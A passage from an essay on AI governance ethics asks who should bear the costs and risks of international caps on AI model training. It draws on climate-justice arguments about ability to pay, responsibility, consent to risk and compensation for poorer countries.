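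Shue illustrates the second principle with three people who have incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900 and are each asked for a third. The rate is the same for everyone, but the poorest person is left with $600 when survival costs $750. A cap is also a uniform rule, but the low cap in the example costs the rich country a larger share of its original income (5%) than the poor country (0.8%). By ability to pay alone, the rich country is already contributing more than its share, and it could reasonably object to paying compensation too.

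The case for compensation has to come from the other two principles. Shue argues that people who lack necessities should not bear the costs of even their own cooperation. He says asking them to do so is like asking a starving man to stop looking for food and help repair someone else's roof. That would justify compensating families in the poor country who can't afford food or medicine, but not its millionaires. The comparison is weaker for AI because a cap that prevents extinction would save those families' lives too, and a government may think that is enough in return for $20. That argument would be much less convincing if the cap mainly protected American banks from cyberattacks.

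Responsibility is a reason to make the frontier states pay, since their companies build the models that make a cap necessary. One objection to this argument in climate ethics is that the early polluters didn't know they were doing harm. Shue replies that punishing them would be unfair but making them pay for the damage would not, because a person who says "I broke it, but I want you to clean it up" is treating others as servants. AI companies can't easily plead ignorance, because their own chief executives have warned about the danger. They could more plausibly say that they haven't done any harm yet. If they obey a low cap, they may never impose the risk they are supposed to pay for.

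Which countries owe the most also depends on which of the two principles is used. Norway can afford to contribute but has trained none of the leading models, so it would owe a lot under ability to pay and almost nothing under responsibility. India would be in the opposite position if an Indian company one day trained a dangerous model while most Indians were still poor. Caney thinks responsibility should count only if people have had a fair share of resources and opportunities. He also sees no reason to apply ability to pay to climate costs alone. If he is right, a rich country that already gives generously to African hospitals might fairly pay less into an AI fund than an equally rich country that gives nothing.

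Under the middle and high caps, the main burden is danger rather than lost income. After a pandemic that most people survived, the states responsible could pay for vaccines and rebuilding. Nobody can compensate anyone after extinction, so any payment for that risk has to be made beforehand. Ability to pay and responsibility can be used to decide who should pay, but not whether a 0.2% risk is acceptable.

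### Consent to danger, and to going without

Many people would say that a 0.2% risk is acceptable only to those who have agreed to it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases the case for regulating dangerous AI on the right to life, which it treats as the right all others depend on. If the United States allowed its companies to train under the high cap, it would be risking the lives of billions of people who had no vote on the decision. This would be wrong even if nobody died, just as throwing a brick from a tall building without looking is wrong even if it hits nobody.

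Driving a car puts strangers at risk without their consent. If everyone had an absolute right not to be exposed to danger, ordinary life would have to stop. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two replies. One is that a risk violates people's rights only above some threshold, and the other is that rights can give way to stronger reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Robert Nozick, a philosopher who took rights very seriously, saw the problem with a threshold. If stealing a penny violates someone's rights, it is hard to see why a small enough chance of killing them should not.

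Sven Ove Hansson argues, in a view the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes, that a risk can be acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to each person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but they all benefit from being allowed to drive. The risks from AI are much less reciprocal, because American and Chinese companies can endanger people in Malawi, while almost nobody in Malawi can endanger them. A fair exchange would have to give Malawians something else, such as guaranteed access to models or a vote on the cap.

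A low cap can fail the same test. If two governments forbid everyone to train larger models, people in poorer countries may go without medicines or income, and nobody consulted them about that either. The right to life can support their objection too. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* cites a UNESCO recommendation that encourages states to use AI to improve health and protect that right.

There is still a good reason to treat the two complaints differently. Most people accept a right not to be killed, but few think they have a right to a product nobody has invented. Shue distinguishes a duty to help others meet their basic needs from a weaker duty not to stop them from meeting those needs themselves. When a cap stops an American company from training a model, Kenyans lose something they might have bought. It is harder to justify stopping a Kenyan university from buying chips for a medical project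 under the same treaty, because that interferes with what Kenyans are doing for themselves. The consent objection to a low cap is therefore strongest against the rules on chips and research that come with it.

Requiring everyone to agree would not work. If the poor country could veto the higher caps and the rich country could veto the low one, there might be no cap at all, and everyone would face the largest risk without having consented to it. A fair say has to be something weaker than a veto, such as the Montreal Protocol's separate majorities of developed and developing countries.

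Compensation satisfies this standard only if people accept it. The poor country is better off under the middle cap with $20 per person than under the low cap with nothing, so its people could reasonably agree to that exchange. If American and Chinese officials imposed the middle cap and sent the money, the figures in the table would be the same, but the officials would have risked other people's lives without their consent.

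### When the level, the costs and the procedure conflict

The low cap costs a poor family the same $20 no matter who chose it. If the rich country repays the $20, the level may be entirely fair. If it doesn't, people who are short of food have to pay for protection against a danger that others created. Changing the cap might not be the right remedy, because the complaint is about who pays.

Caney asks what countries should do when others won't do their share. They can keep the target and take on more than their fair share, or do only their fair share and accept a weaker target. If rich countries refused to compensate anyone for the low cap, poorer countries would have a similar choice between accepting the $20 loss and pressing for the middle cap. In the example they should accept the loss, because the middle cap is even worse for them. If the middle cap offered a larger gain or a smaller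 risk, they should press for it. How to divide the costs fairly and what cap level is fair are separate questions, but their answers can depend on each other.

A good procedure doesn't guarantee a good result. All the world's governments could vote for a high cap because their ministers expected to get rich from it. If two governments chose a sensible level in secret, people in other countries would have a legitimate complaint about how the cap was set, but that alone wouldn't be a reason to change the level.

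### Does fairness matter if everyone could die?

If a cap might prevent extinction, arguing over who loses $20 can seem frivolous. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an extreme version of this view, which it traces to an earlier paper by Bostrom. In this version, utilitarians who count all future people equally should make reducing extinction risk "priority number one, two, three and four". The table counts only people alive now. Including future generations would favour the low cap, as long as governments could be trusted to raise it later.

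This is a serious argument about where to set the cap, but a weak one against compensation. Moving $80 from a rich person to four poor people doesn't make a training run more dangerous, so even someone who cares only about survival has no reason to prefer that the poor pay.

They may also have a practical reason to care about fairness, because countries could reject or evade a cap they thought unfair. Bostrom lists secret AI programmes among the ways an international pause could backfire. Suppose the low cap without compensation had a 10% chance of collapsing, and the race that followed had a 3% chance of ending in extinction. The overall risk of extinction would be 0.3%, more than under a middle cap that everyone obeyed. If paying $20 a head kept the low cap in force, it would make everyone safer at little cost.

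The history of climate and ozone talks gives this reply some support. Kingston (2021), in *International Law as a Basis for a Feasible Ability-to-pay Principle*, argues that a workable principle of justice must also persuade people who don't already agree with it. Some philosophers would keep climate costs separate from wider arguments about global justice, on the grounds that governments will never settle those. Caney answers that adding issues to a negotiation can also make a deal easier, as adding money and technology did in the ozone talks.

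However, the need for acceptance protects only countries whose refusal would matter. As with compensation, that means India rather than Chad, so the case for treating Chad fairly has to be a moral one.
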